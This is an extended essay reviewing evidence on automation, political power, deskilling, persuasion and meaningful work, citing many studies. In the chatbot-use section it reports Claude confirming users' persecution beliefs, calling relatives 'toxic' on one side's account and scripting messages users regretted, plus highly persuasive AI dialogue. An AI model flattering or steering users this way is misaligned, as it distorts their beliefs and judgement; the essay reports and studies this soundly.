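New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* gives figures from their later book. In rich countries that mobilised for the First World War, the top rate of income tax rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent in 1920. In those that did not, it rose from 10 to 17 per cent. Mobilising for the Second World War made less difference, partly because countries that stayed out of it also raised their rates sharply.

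According to the political science site Good Authority, only wars of mass mobilisation went with higher taxes on large fortunes, which would be odd if governments taxed the rich simply because wars are expensive. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012), a separate study of inheritance taxes, found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised them and little evidence that giving more people the vote did.

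In most of the countries concerned, ordinary voters could have demanded heavy taxes on inherited wealth without waiting for a war, but they seem to have succeeded mainly when they could point to a sacrifice that the rich had not shared. This is a reason to doubt that redundant people will vote themselves an income.

War debt could still explain some of the pattern, because countries that mobilised also borrowed heavily. *The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) separates the two by comparing places within England and Wales, which shared the same national debt but had different death rates. It matches the home addresses of British soldiers who died in the First World War to 509 parliamentary constituencies. For each extra percentage point of local conscripts who died, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote in elections between 1918 and 1935.

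Members of Parliament from places with many deaths were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, whatever their party, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives. Tchaouchev accepts that the need to repay debt probably mattered as well. Grief did not always push voters to the left, and he cites a study of Germany in which the extreme right won more support in places with more war deaths.

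The rich could also resist higher taxes. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where they lacked the economic resources to prevent it. If AI made its owners far richer while everybody else lost their bargaining power, the owners would be well equipped to block such taxes.

Armies have since needed fewer people, and the argument from shared sacrifice has weakened. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, reports that supporters of progressive taxes were on the defensive as memories of the world wars faded. A summary of the book by the campaign group Canadians for Tax Fairness attributes the change partly to technology that lets states fight with smaller forces.

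Governments that stopped needing mass armies did not take back the vote. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, the United States ended its draft in 1973, and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. People who have never served can still vote in all three countries. These governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes, so they had lost only one of their reasons for listening to them. But the vote has survived better than the taxes, and *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts roughly that people will keep the vote without being able to get much with it.

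### People whom nobody needs

Pensioners, children and many severely disabled people produce little that an employer would pay for, but rich democracies spend large sums on them. Since 2011, British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 per cent, which is a better guarantee than most workers have on their wages.

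The most likely reason is that pensioners vote in large numbers. The British state could function without them, but a politician who wants to win an election cannot ignore them. Elections make politicians need votes, and automation does not reduce that need. A party would have the same reason to court ten million redundant voters as it now has to court ten million pensioners.

Children cannot vote, and some disabled people never will. A defender of the original claim can reply that others protect them: parents who work and pay tax, relatives who vote, and healthy people who know that they could become disabled. On this view, people who are not needed have rights only because people who are needed protect them, and that protection would end if everyone became redundant.

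The reply is partly right, since a child in care usually has a harder time than one whose parents can threaten to sue the school. Still, parents' love for their children does not depend on the parents' market value, and workers who support pensions are often thinking of their mothers. Those motives would survive automation, but parents and workers would lose the ability to back up their demands by withholding something.

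Another reply is that countries such as Norway already had strong institutions when the oil money arrived. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969, so parliament, courts and newspapers could watch how the government used the income. Ross notes that large discoveries seem to have done no harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. If existing institutions are enough, today's democracies have a good chance of surviving automation. But Norway still pays for most of its public spending with ordinary taxes, so its government has always needed its citizens' money.

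Timor-Leste is a harder case for both sides. When it became independent in 2002, it was poor, recently devastated by violence, and already known to have oil. Between 2008 and 2022 its petroleum fund paid for about 85 per cent of government spending. It had none of Norway's advantages, yet power has passed peacefully between rival parties several times. Its main parties believed in democracy, had won wide public support during the struggle for independence, and were too evenly matched for one of them to dominate. Political beliefs and rivalry between leaders can evidently keep a democracy going even when the government hardly needs its citizens' taxes.

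Neither country shows what would happen if a leader who needed nobody's help tried to end democracy. Suppose a president has lost an election and is deciding whether to ignore the result. If taxes on ordinary people's wages and spending provide 80 per cent of revenue, and half of those people stop working and paying in protest, the government loses 40 per cent of its income. If such taxes provide 10 per cent, the same protest removes only 5 per cent, and the government can probably carry on. Soldiers and officials could then still stop the president by refusing to obey, which is why the fear of AI-enabled coups matters so much here. Voting can protect people the state does not need, provided that somebody can still make the losers leave office.

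### Decisions handed to machines

People can also keep the vote but lose influence over decisions that officials make between elections. Danaher welcomes an end to necessary work but worries about "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argued that relying on algorithms for public decisions threatens the legitimacy of those decisions, even if they are good.

Danaher modelled the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Estlund thought that some people may well know better than the rest of us how to govern, but that this does not oblige us to accept them as rulers. Danaher thinks the same is true of machines. In his view, a public decision should come from a procedure that the people affected can understand and take part in, and algorithms tend to make both harder.

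Suppose a council uses an AI system to allocate flats, and the system correctly picks the families who would benefit most. A mother who is turned down asks why, and the official can tell her only that she scored 61 and needed 64. She might have been able to explain that her son's illness had got worse, but nobody knows whether the system considered his illness at all. In Danaher's view, the council has wronged her even if another family needed the flat more.

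If nobody can follow an algorithm's reasoning, even experts cannot challenge that reasoning on everyone else's behalf. Most voters do not understand how a central bank sets interest rates either, and few people call that illegitimate, but other economists can follow the bank's reasoning and criticise it in public, and parliament can question the governor.

Danaher distinguishes hidden systems, which people could understand if the owners allowed inspection, from opaque ones, which would remain hard to understand even then. He considers resisting such systems and finding ways to live with them, and doubts that either would work without giving up other things people value. Resistance could lead to worse decisions. A human reviewer could help people live with the systems only if she understood them.

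### The Horizon scandal

Skidelsky illustrates unaccountable technology with the Horizon case, which involved an ordinary accounting system. The Post Office began installing Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. When the software showed money missing, the Post Office held the local postmaster responsible and brought many of the prosecutions itself. Skidelsky told the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) that thousands were wrongly convicted. The usual figure for wrongful convictions is over 900, though thousands more people lost money, their businesses or their reputations.

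English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. A postmaster could hardly produce that evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records. Lee Castleton, a postmaster in Bridlington, could not afford a lawyer when the Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He lost in 2007, and the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs.

In the same interview, Skidelsky says that no one really knew the machine was faulty, and that once the fault came to light, many people, including the manufacturers, had an interest in suppressing it. But the first report of the public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, published in July 2025, found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors, while the Post Office went on treating the system's figures as reliable.

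In Danaher's terms, Horizon was mainly hidden rather than opaque. After 555 claimants forced disclosure of the evidence, a High Court judge could understand the faults well enough to rule in 2019 that the software contained bugs and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. With a modern AI system, the court might obtain every file and still be unable to explain why the system flagged one postmaster and not another.

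The case also complicates the idea that being needed protects people. The Post Office could not have run its branches without postmasters, but it could replace any one of them, and many believed no one else had the same problem. By the time Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024, many victims had long since left their branches, so they had no work to withhold. They won through the courts, persistent journalism and a television drama that made millions of voters angry. Appeals to conscience can succeed without economic leverage, but this one took more than twenty years, and some victims died before it succeeded.

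### Advice and decisions

Governments usually say that their AI only advises and that a person decides. The British government's tool Consult, for example, sorts replies to public consultations by theme. It was first used live in 2025, on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Officials still decide what to do about the replies, but if the tool puts an unusual objection under the wrong heading, a minister may never hear of it.

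In June 2025 the agency that runs Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, announced a trial in six states. From January 2026, private companies were due to use AI to help judge whether certain treatments are necessary before Medicare pays for them. A qualified clinician has to make any decision to refuse, but the companies earn a share of the money they save. If a clinician has five minutes for each case and an employer that profits from refusals, she may sign a refusal without making up her own mind.

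Albania has gone furthest in handing government decisions to AI, at least in what it has announced. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement and said it would gradually take over decisions on government contracts. He hoped it would end corruption, which is a serious reason for wanting a machine to decide. But a company that lost a contract could ask a human minister to explain the decision to parliament. If Diella chose the winner, the company would have to question Rama or the engineers, who might not know the reason.

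### How to find out

Experiments could show whether officials who use AI still make the decisions. An office could secretly insert 100 wrong recommendations among the genuine ones and count how many its staff corrected before anyone was affected. If staff corrected 90, they would be treating the recommendations as advice, but if they corrected only five, the system would be making the decisions, even if officials had the legal authority to make them. The office could also check whether people who appealed received reasons they could dispute, and how often a good argument changed the result.

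The larger question of whether people would keep political power will take longer to answer. The best evidence would come from established democracies that start getting most of their revenue from AI companies instead of wages. Researchers could check whether their governments still changed course when voters wanted something the companies opposed, such as a higher tax on data centres. They would need to compare these countries with democracies where jobs had also disappeared but revenue still came from many sources. Otherwise they might repeat the mistake Andersen and Ross found in the count of oil states, and overlook a loss of influence because every country was changing at once.

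If voters in the first group kept getting their way for ten or twenty years, that would be good evidence that voters' power does not depend on the state needing them. If they got their way less and less while elections continued on schedule, that would begin to suggest that Norway had stayed democratic partly because it still needed its taxpayers. The most direct test would be a leader who refused to leave office, which would show whether the soldiers, or whatever had replaced them, obeyed the court or the leader.

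## Whether people can still judge facts for themselves

Planting a hundred wrong recommendations in an office would show whether its officials still make decisions, but only if somebody could tell which recommendations were wrong. Voters and judges also need to be able to find out what is true. If they couldn't, they could keep all their present powers and still use them badly.

People could lose the ability to judge facts in three ways. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read X-rays. After a few years, its radiologist may have lost the skill to find a fracture without help. Or she may still have the skill but have lost the standing to have her judgement count, because the hospital follows the AI whenever the two disagree. A patient who wants to know which of them was right may then find that every other hospital uses the same AI, so the public has lost a common means of checking. Better training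 might restore the radiologist's skill, but it would not make the hospital act on her judgement.

### Practising with AI

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested AI tutors in an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute maths sessions. Some pupils practised with "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used "GPT Tutor", which gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. The rest practised without AI.

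During practice, grades were 48 per cent higher with GPT Base and 127 per cent higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had it, while those who had used GPT Tutor did little or no worse. According to Knowledge at Wharton, pupils who used AI, including high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned, which would give them little reason to practise the skills they lacked.

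The comparison between the two tutors suggests that the harm came from giving pupils the answers. But the pupils all attended one school and were still learning the skill, so the result is weak evidence about adults who learned maths before AI existed.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in all. In the first, 354 Americans worked through fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant for the first twelve problems and lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57 per cent of those three, compared with 74 per cent for people who never had the assistant, and they skipped more of them.

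That gap was probably too large. The researchers had dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the AI could pass this test even if they couldn't do fractions at all. They dropped 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. In the second experiment they avoided this problem by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77, and the difference in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance.

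People who asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. The AI users chose for themselves how to use it, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, although the groups had scored similarly beforehand.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect among 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 63.5 per cent on a test they took without it immediately afterwards, compared with 56.3 per cent for the others. A week later they still led by 53.9 to 50 per cent, and also wrote better essays unaided.

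The two sets of experiments differ in whether they rewarded performance. Liu's participants got the same pay however many problems they solved, and 61 per cent of those with AI in the second experiment said they had used it mainly for answers. The Middlebury students earned more if they did well on the tests. Of those who used AI, only 9 per cent used it mainly to do the work for them, and most asked it to explain things. People can evidently learn from AI when they have a reason to learn. Teachers can encourage this too. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a learning gain from AI that teachers had designed for the purpose.

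Employers usually pay for finished work, which puts many employees closer to Liu's participants. Contractor and Reyes review research on employees, and the results are mixed. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test without AI. Autor and colleagues (2026) found that after using an AI drafting assistant, senior patent lawyers did better work on their own but junior ones did not, perhaps because the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from its drafts.

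### Doctors after AI

The best evidence on experts who already have a skill comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The researchers compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it (795) and in the three months after (648). The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. At that rate, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients.

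Patients were not randomly assigned to AI, so those before and after may have differed. For example, if doctors tended to use AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the other patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

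A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
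|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but they did no better or worse afterwards than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. This trial was not randomised either, and it was too small to be conclusive. Within its margin of error, the experienced doctors' true detection rate could have fallen from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as far as in Poland. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls its results reassuring.

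The Polish doctors may have suffered more because they were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had to do without it for months and could get back into practice. If so, experts could recover from relying on AI as long as they sometimes had to work without it. This evidence concerns only one visual skill and an AI that just points things out. A doctor who let AI make the whole diagnosis might lose more skill.

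### Skills that do not come back

Experiments that last an hour or a few months cannot show whether people lose a skill permanently. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) offers a mathematical model in which the loss can be permanent. The model tracks a person's competence, which is how well she would do a task without a tool, and her reliance, which is the share of steps she leaves to the tool.

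A user's competence *c* changes at the rate *r*(1 − *x*)(*T* − *c*) − *μxc*. Her reliance on the tool is *x*, *r* is how fast she learns from the steps she does herself, and *μ* is how fast she forgets by leaving steps to the tool. *T* is the tool's transparency, the fraction of its workings that she can rebuild in her head. It is close to 1 for a map and low for satellite navigation, which gives directions without showing how it chose them.

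Suppose *r* and *μ* are both 0.1 a week, the tool is fully transparent and a navigator's competence is 0.8. If she leaves a fifth of the steps to the tool, she gains 0.016 a week from practice and loses 0.016 from disuse, so her competence stays at 0.8. If she leaves half to it, she at first gains 0.01 a week and loses 0.04. If she kept leaving half to it, her competence would eventually settle at 0.5. But in the model, people rely on a tool more as their competence falls, so she may start leaving nearly everything to it and lose nearly all her skill.

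A skill is harder to recover than to keep. With the settings Krakauer chose, a well-trained person keeps her skill until the tool's availability, on a scale from 0 to 1, passes about 0.87. Once she has lost it, availability has to drop to about 0.38 before she recovers it. Someone who never learned the skill becomes dependent at about 0.38. It can therefore happen that a person who learned arithmetic before getting a calculator keeps the skill while someone with the same calculator who never learned it becomes dependent. Krakauer concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding agents.

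He grades the evidence for each part of the model, and its strength varies. Skills do fade with disuse. A review of 53 studies found almost no loss just after training and a large loss after a year, and mental skills faded about twice as fast as physical ones. But the evidence that a person can get stuck in one of two lasting conditions is only indirect. It comes mainly from airline pilots who lose confidence in flying by hand and so leave more to the autopilot.

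His most pessimistic claim, that an opaque tool destroys skill however expert the user, depends heavily on the model's assumption that nobody's competence can exceed what the tool reveals. But a doctor who learned to find adenomas from other doctors knows things that no AI had to reveal to her, and she can keep learning from colleagues and laboratory results.

### Handing over goals

Krakauer extends the model from skills to goals. Normally a person decides what to aim for and the tool helps her get there. Suppose a woman of 50 asks an AI what to do with her savings. If she is sure she wants to retire at 60, the AI only has to find suitable investments. If she can't decide whether to retire, move abroad or help her daughter buy a house, she may ask it which to choose. Krakauer argues that when the goal is uncertain and the tool is better than the person at working out what to do, the tool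 will end up setting the goal, because that is the quickest way to reach one, and the person will become the means of carrying it out.

He thinks she could not take the decision back, because she would have to rebuild the AI's model of her finances, health and prospects in her own head, and that model is far too large. He calls the change irreversible in his abstract, but later says only that it becomes "difficult to reverse".

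Taking back a decision need not require so much. A patient can refuse an operation without having studied medicine, and the woman with the savings can ignore the AI and help her daughter. She would lose the assurance that she was choosing wisely, which might well stop her. But Krakauer treats the right goal as something out in the world that the better forecaster finds first, even though whether she would rather live abroad or help her daughter is partly up to her. His table grading the evidence does not cover the loss of goals, so this part of his model is conjecture.

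In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. He imagines an AGI that sincerely acts in people's interests and makes better decisions than they do. People would do better by obeying it than by deciding for themselves, and he expects them to obey. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot manage their own affairs.

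Two of Krook's assumptions conflict. He says it would be illogical for people to make their own decisions and get worse results, but also that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy. If autonomy is worth that much, it is logical to accept worse results to keep it. His fear makes more sense as a prediction about habit. Nobody would give up their autonomy all at once, but someone might let an AI choose tonight's dinner, and later a job.

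### What people ask chatbots to decide

*Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of this habit in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. An automated tool rated each conversation, so that no researcher read users' messages. The tool rated the risk of situational disempowerment, in which a user's beliefs are distorted or their judgements and actions are not really their own.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But if the rate were one in 2,000, a service with 10 million conversations a day would still have 5,000 such cases daily. They were more common when people talked about relationships, lifestyle or health than when they asked about technical matters.

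In some conversations Claude confirmed users' beliefs that somebody was persecuting them. In others it called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side of the story. Some users, over a hundred or more exchanges, asked it to write romantic messages and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. A few later regretted what they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me".

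Users gave these conversations better ratings than average. This is worrying because AI companies use such ratings in training, so a company trying to please its customers could make the problem worse. Among rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust the AI with more personal matters.

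The figures measure the risk of harm more than actual harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next or what they really value. The tool also processed each conversation separately, so it could miss someone who asked for a little guidance every day for a year.

Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and has an obvious interest in low figures. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they had some reason to hope for high ones. The paper does report some findings that reflect badly on Anthropic, including that a system it had trained to prefer helpful and honest answers sometimes preferred the disempowering ones. Outsiders cannot reread the conversations to check the ratings, and the results may not hold for other companies' chatbots. Ideally, independent researchers would repeat the study on several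 companies' chatbots, with users who agreed to take part and to say months later how things had turned out.

### Trust that moves to the machine

An expert can keep her skill and still find that her judgement no longer counts. Malone, Afroogh and colleagues (2024), in *When Trust is Zero Sum*, argue that trust is often a rival good, like a job that only one applicant can have. If a doctor recommends surgery and a program recommends waiting, the patient can follow only one of them. Each time the patient follows the program, the doctor loses some trust, even though she keeps her post and salary.

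For example, a hospital might let a nurse act on her judgement only when an AI system agrees with her, and follow the system when it does not. If they disagree in eight cases out of a hundred, the hospital follows the system in those eight, and in the other 92 it would have done the same thing without her. Her judgement has made no difference to any of the hundred patients, though the hospital may sincerely say that the system only double-checks her work.

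Malone and colleagues call this an epistemic harm, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. They think the dignity people get from work comes largely from making decisions and taking responsibility for them. The harm can also be unfair. If patients trust male doctors most, then AI, then female doctors, a hospital that follows its patients' preferences will replace the female doctors first. A nurse also has more to lose than a surgeon when a machine overrules them, because the surgeon has a reputation to protect her.

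Their remedy is adversarial collaboration. The doctor would make a diagnosis first. The AI would then look for evidence against it, suggest other explanations or make the best case for the opposite view, without giving a diagnosis of its own. The doctor would answer the objections and decide again. Patients would never have to choose between her and the machine. This might also protect her skill, for much the same reason that hints harmed Bastani's pupils less than answers did.

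Malone and colleagues recommend this mainly where mistakes do little harm, as when a DJ chooses songs, or where the person knows something the AI doesn't, such as whether a patient will keep to a treatment. They accept that when a doctor is judging whether a tumour is cancerous, getting the right answer matters more than her standing.

This is honest, but it concedes a lot, because people often most want their judgement to count in decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. The design also might not keep the human in charge. If the AI's objections proved right nine times in ten, a sensible doctor would start deferring to them, and her hospital would soon ask her to explain herself whenever she didn't. Adversarial collaboration works best while people and machines make different mistakes and neither is clearly better.

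### Arguing with a machine

People who cannot check a claim themselves often listen to both sides argue about it. This works less well if one side is much more persuasive for reasons unrelated to being right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and people in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them.

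| Who did the persuading | How far they shifted opinion, in points | How much further AI shifted it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters chose the policies, got about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. They still lost, even after 43 of them were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers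 did.

The AI won largely by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Over six replies, the AI wrote roughly 1,760 words and the debater 320. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Few people can check 1,760 words of argument in 14 minutes, so most probably judge the argument by how well informed it seems.

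The result has limits. The participants heard only one side, whereas in an election both parties could use AI. They also typed instead of talking face to face. The experiment measured how far opinions moved, but not whether they moved away from the truth, and a person who changes her mind about a policy may have been wrong before.

AI can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories, and others in which it talked people into them. The same skill serves both purposes, so whether AI corrects or spreads false beliefs depends largely on who instructs it.

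*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such corrections last. People judged whether news items were real, discussed them with an AI that offered evidence, and then judged new items without it. The AI improved their judgement by 21 per cent while they were using it, but over time their ability to spot false items on their own fell by 15.3 per cent. They had learned that particular stories were false without learning how to tell, much as Bastani's pupils had solved problems without learning the maths. Somebody who always has a truthful AI to hand may not notice that she lacks this skill unless the AI's owner changes what it tells her.

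### When everyone relies on the same source

The fear of "knowledge collapse" is that a society could lose knowledge because each person finds it easier to ask a machine than to learn. Knowledge lasts partly because some people test claims that others repeat. A local historian who stops visiting archives because AI can summarise other historians' work saves a lot of time. But she no longer finds documents that show those historians were wrong, and the AI cannot summarise documents that nobody has found.

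Krakauer's model includes a version of this for whole populations. Suppose learning to navigate takes 10 units of effort, and getting lost when the tool fails wastes 100. If nearly everyone uses the tool, its makers keep it reliable, and it fails only 5 per cent of the time. Relying on it then wastes an average of 5 units, so nobody bothers to learn. If hardly anyone uses it, it may fail 30 per cent of the time. Relying on it then wastes an average of 30 units, so everybody learns. Both conditions are stable, and the society switches between them when the failure rate crosses 10 per cent. Krakauer notes that a society can get stuck in dependence even if widespread competence would be better, for instance because a rare failure would strand everyone at once.

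He calls the evidence for this part strong, but it comes from economists' work on machines taking over tasks from workers. A firm that automates a task usually still gets the task done. Research on jobs cannot show whether a society that stops checking facts loses them.

The model also treats knowledge as a single skill that people either have or lack. But for most skills, a society needs only some people who have them. Very few people can read cuneiform, the writing of ancient Mesopotamia, but historians can still catch a bad translation. Knowledge would collapse only if the last few people who could check something stopped checking it, or if nobody could tell them apart from people who only claimed to know.

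### Relying on experts

The main objection to all these fears is that people have always relied on others for most of what they believe. Hardly anyone who boards an aeroplane could check its wings. *Who's in Charge?* itself says that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, citing sailors who stopped steering by the stars once they had satellite navigation. On this view, AI is one more source of expertise, and often a better one than people could afford before.

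The objection is right about individuals, but passengers can trust the wings because other people can check them. Engineers at rival companies can repeat the calculations, and independent investigators examine the wreckage after a crash. Relying on AI is equally safe if somebody independent can still find its mistakes. That person needs the skill to recognise a mistake, access to the evidence (which the postmasters in the Horizon case lacked for years), and enough standing for others to act on the findings.

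A doctor who checks an AI's work also has to make different mistakes from the AI. Suppose each misses 10 tumours in every 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about one tumour in 100. If the doctor learned to read scans from the AI, or the hospital replaces her with a second AI trained on the same scans, both may miss the same ten, and the check would then catch none of the first AI's misses.

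Some claims are easy to check even when they are hard to discover. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 2,021, but if a machine suggests 43 and 47, anyone can check by multiplying them. A sceptic can test a computer program by running it, or a weather forecast by waiting until tomorrow. In such fields, people could let machines do most of the discovery and still be able to judge the results. The danger is greater where checking takes as much skill as the original judgement, or where the truth becomes known too late to help, as with a diagnosis, a criminal conviction or a claim about what caused a war.

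In those fields, a human checker can be worth keeping even after machines become more accurate than she is. Suppose an AI misreads 10 X-rays in 1,000 and a radiologist misreads 50, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 59 of the 1,000. The AI will be right in about 50 of those cases, and the radiologist in the other nine or ten. A hospital that stopped consulting her because the AI is usually right would have no way of finding those nine or ten mistakes.

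## Whether a meaningful life depends on being needed

A radiologist who catches nine or ten of an AI's mistakes is still needed, but barely. If the AI improved until she caught none, the hospital might keep paying her to read X-rays. She would still have her income and her occupation, but she might feel that both had become pointless.

Metaphysical redundancy is the loss of the belief that people have a special place in the world. A person can lose this belief and still think her own effort matters, or the other way round. A nurse who is busy all day may be sure her work matters and still be disturbed that a machine can write better poems than she can. A 2023 essay in the New Statesman calls AI partly "a metaphysical shock".

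### Shame before machines

The German philosopher Günther Anders described such a shock in *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956) and called it "Promethean shame", after Prometheus, who in Greek myth gave people fire. According to Toscano's *The Promethean Gap*, the idea came from a friend's remark on a tour of a Californian factory. The friend was ashamed of "having become instead of having been made", because nobody had designed him the way engineers had designed the machines in front of him.

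Anders thought people no longer took pride in machines, because hardly anyone has a hand in making what they use. In a passage that appears in Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026), he described a man seeing a computer for the first time. The man marvels at what the machine can do, and it "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame". He does not congratulate himself on belonging to the species that built it. Political Theology Network's *on the soul and its discontents* describes a similar response to ChatGPT and even to spell check, in which people go blank and defer to the machine.

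Anders also thought people envied products for being replaceable. If a light bulb fails, another from the same batch is just as good, but a person who wears out has no spare. This envy fits oddly with the fear of redundancy, since people with that fear dread being replaceable.

Anders exaggerated on purpose because he believed that some things are invisible unless magnified. Exaggeration can draw attention to a feeling but can't show how common it is, and most people feel no shame beside a crane that can lift more than they can. Dawsey (2026) objects in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* that Anders blames machines for shame that capitalism may cause. A packer who can't keep up with a conveyor belt may feel ashamed mainly because her manager has set its speed and scolds her for falling behind, in which case a slower belt or a kinder manager might end the shame.

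Anders had earlier used the Prometheus myth to argue that people never had a special place in the world. Political Theology Network's *promethean speculations* describes his reading of the myth, in which human beings start out "superfluous in the world", unfinished and without a fixed nature. If he was right, people have no special place for machines to take away, though machines can still take away their belief that they have one.

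Skidelsky's "spiritual extinction" differs from Promethean shame because its victims may feel content. He told INET that redundancy could leave people "zombie-like and prisoners of a logic that is essentially alien". In a 2018 lecture, he asked whether technology was making people redundant as "producers of meaning" as well as of wealth. He recommended slowing automation and guaranteeing incomes, but admitted that neither would help people "feel at home" in a world governed by an inhuman logic.

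Skidelsky's fear that people will become prisoners of an alien logic is hard to test, because he could treat their contentment as a symptom of that imprisonment. The fear also has less to do with being unneeded than he suggests. A call-centre worker who reads out whatever appears on her screen may be a prisoner in this sense all day even though she is needed, while a retired man who grows leeks for his own table isn't one, although nobody needs him to grow them.

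### Lederman's argument

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, asks whether human life would be worse if people lost all necessary work. He has felt dread at the prospect about once a week since ChatGPT appeared. He considers the best case, in which AI kills nobody, everyone has enough, and machines do everything better than people.

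He first considers discoveries, which he grew up thinking of as the grand prizes of life. They are scarce, because nobody can be the first to see a place that someone else has already seen. When Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, he was devastated to be there "without the reward of priority". If machines made every discovery first, nobody could live a life devoted to discovery, and if discovery is good in itself, that loss might be irreparable.

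Lederman concludes that discovery is not good in itself. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life any worse, because he still relieved enormous suffering. In Lederman's view, discovery matters because of the joy it gives the discoverer, the understanding it brings, and the problems it solves.

The example does not fully support his argument. Fleming loses nothing to the aliens because they never gave anyone on Earth their penicillin. If a machine had supplied doctors with the drug in 1920, Fleming would have lost the chance to save the lives his discovery saved, as well as the chance to be first. Likewise, when AI finds a cure before a scientist does, she loses the chance to be useful as well as the chance to be first.

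Lederman calls usefulness "service". In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that gave the word "robot" its modern use, a factory manager promises that robots will free everybody from the degradation of labour. His engineer replies that there was "something good in service". Lederman agrees that meeting other people's needs makes a person's own life go better. He therefore thinks the end of necessary work would be a real loss, but not a loss on balance.

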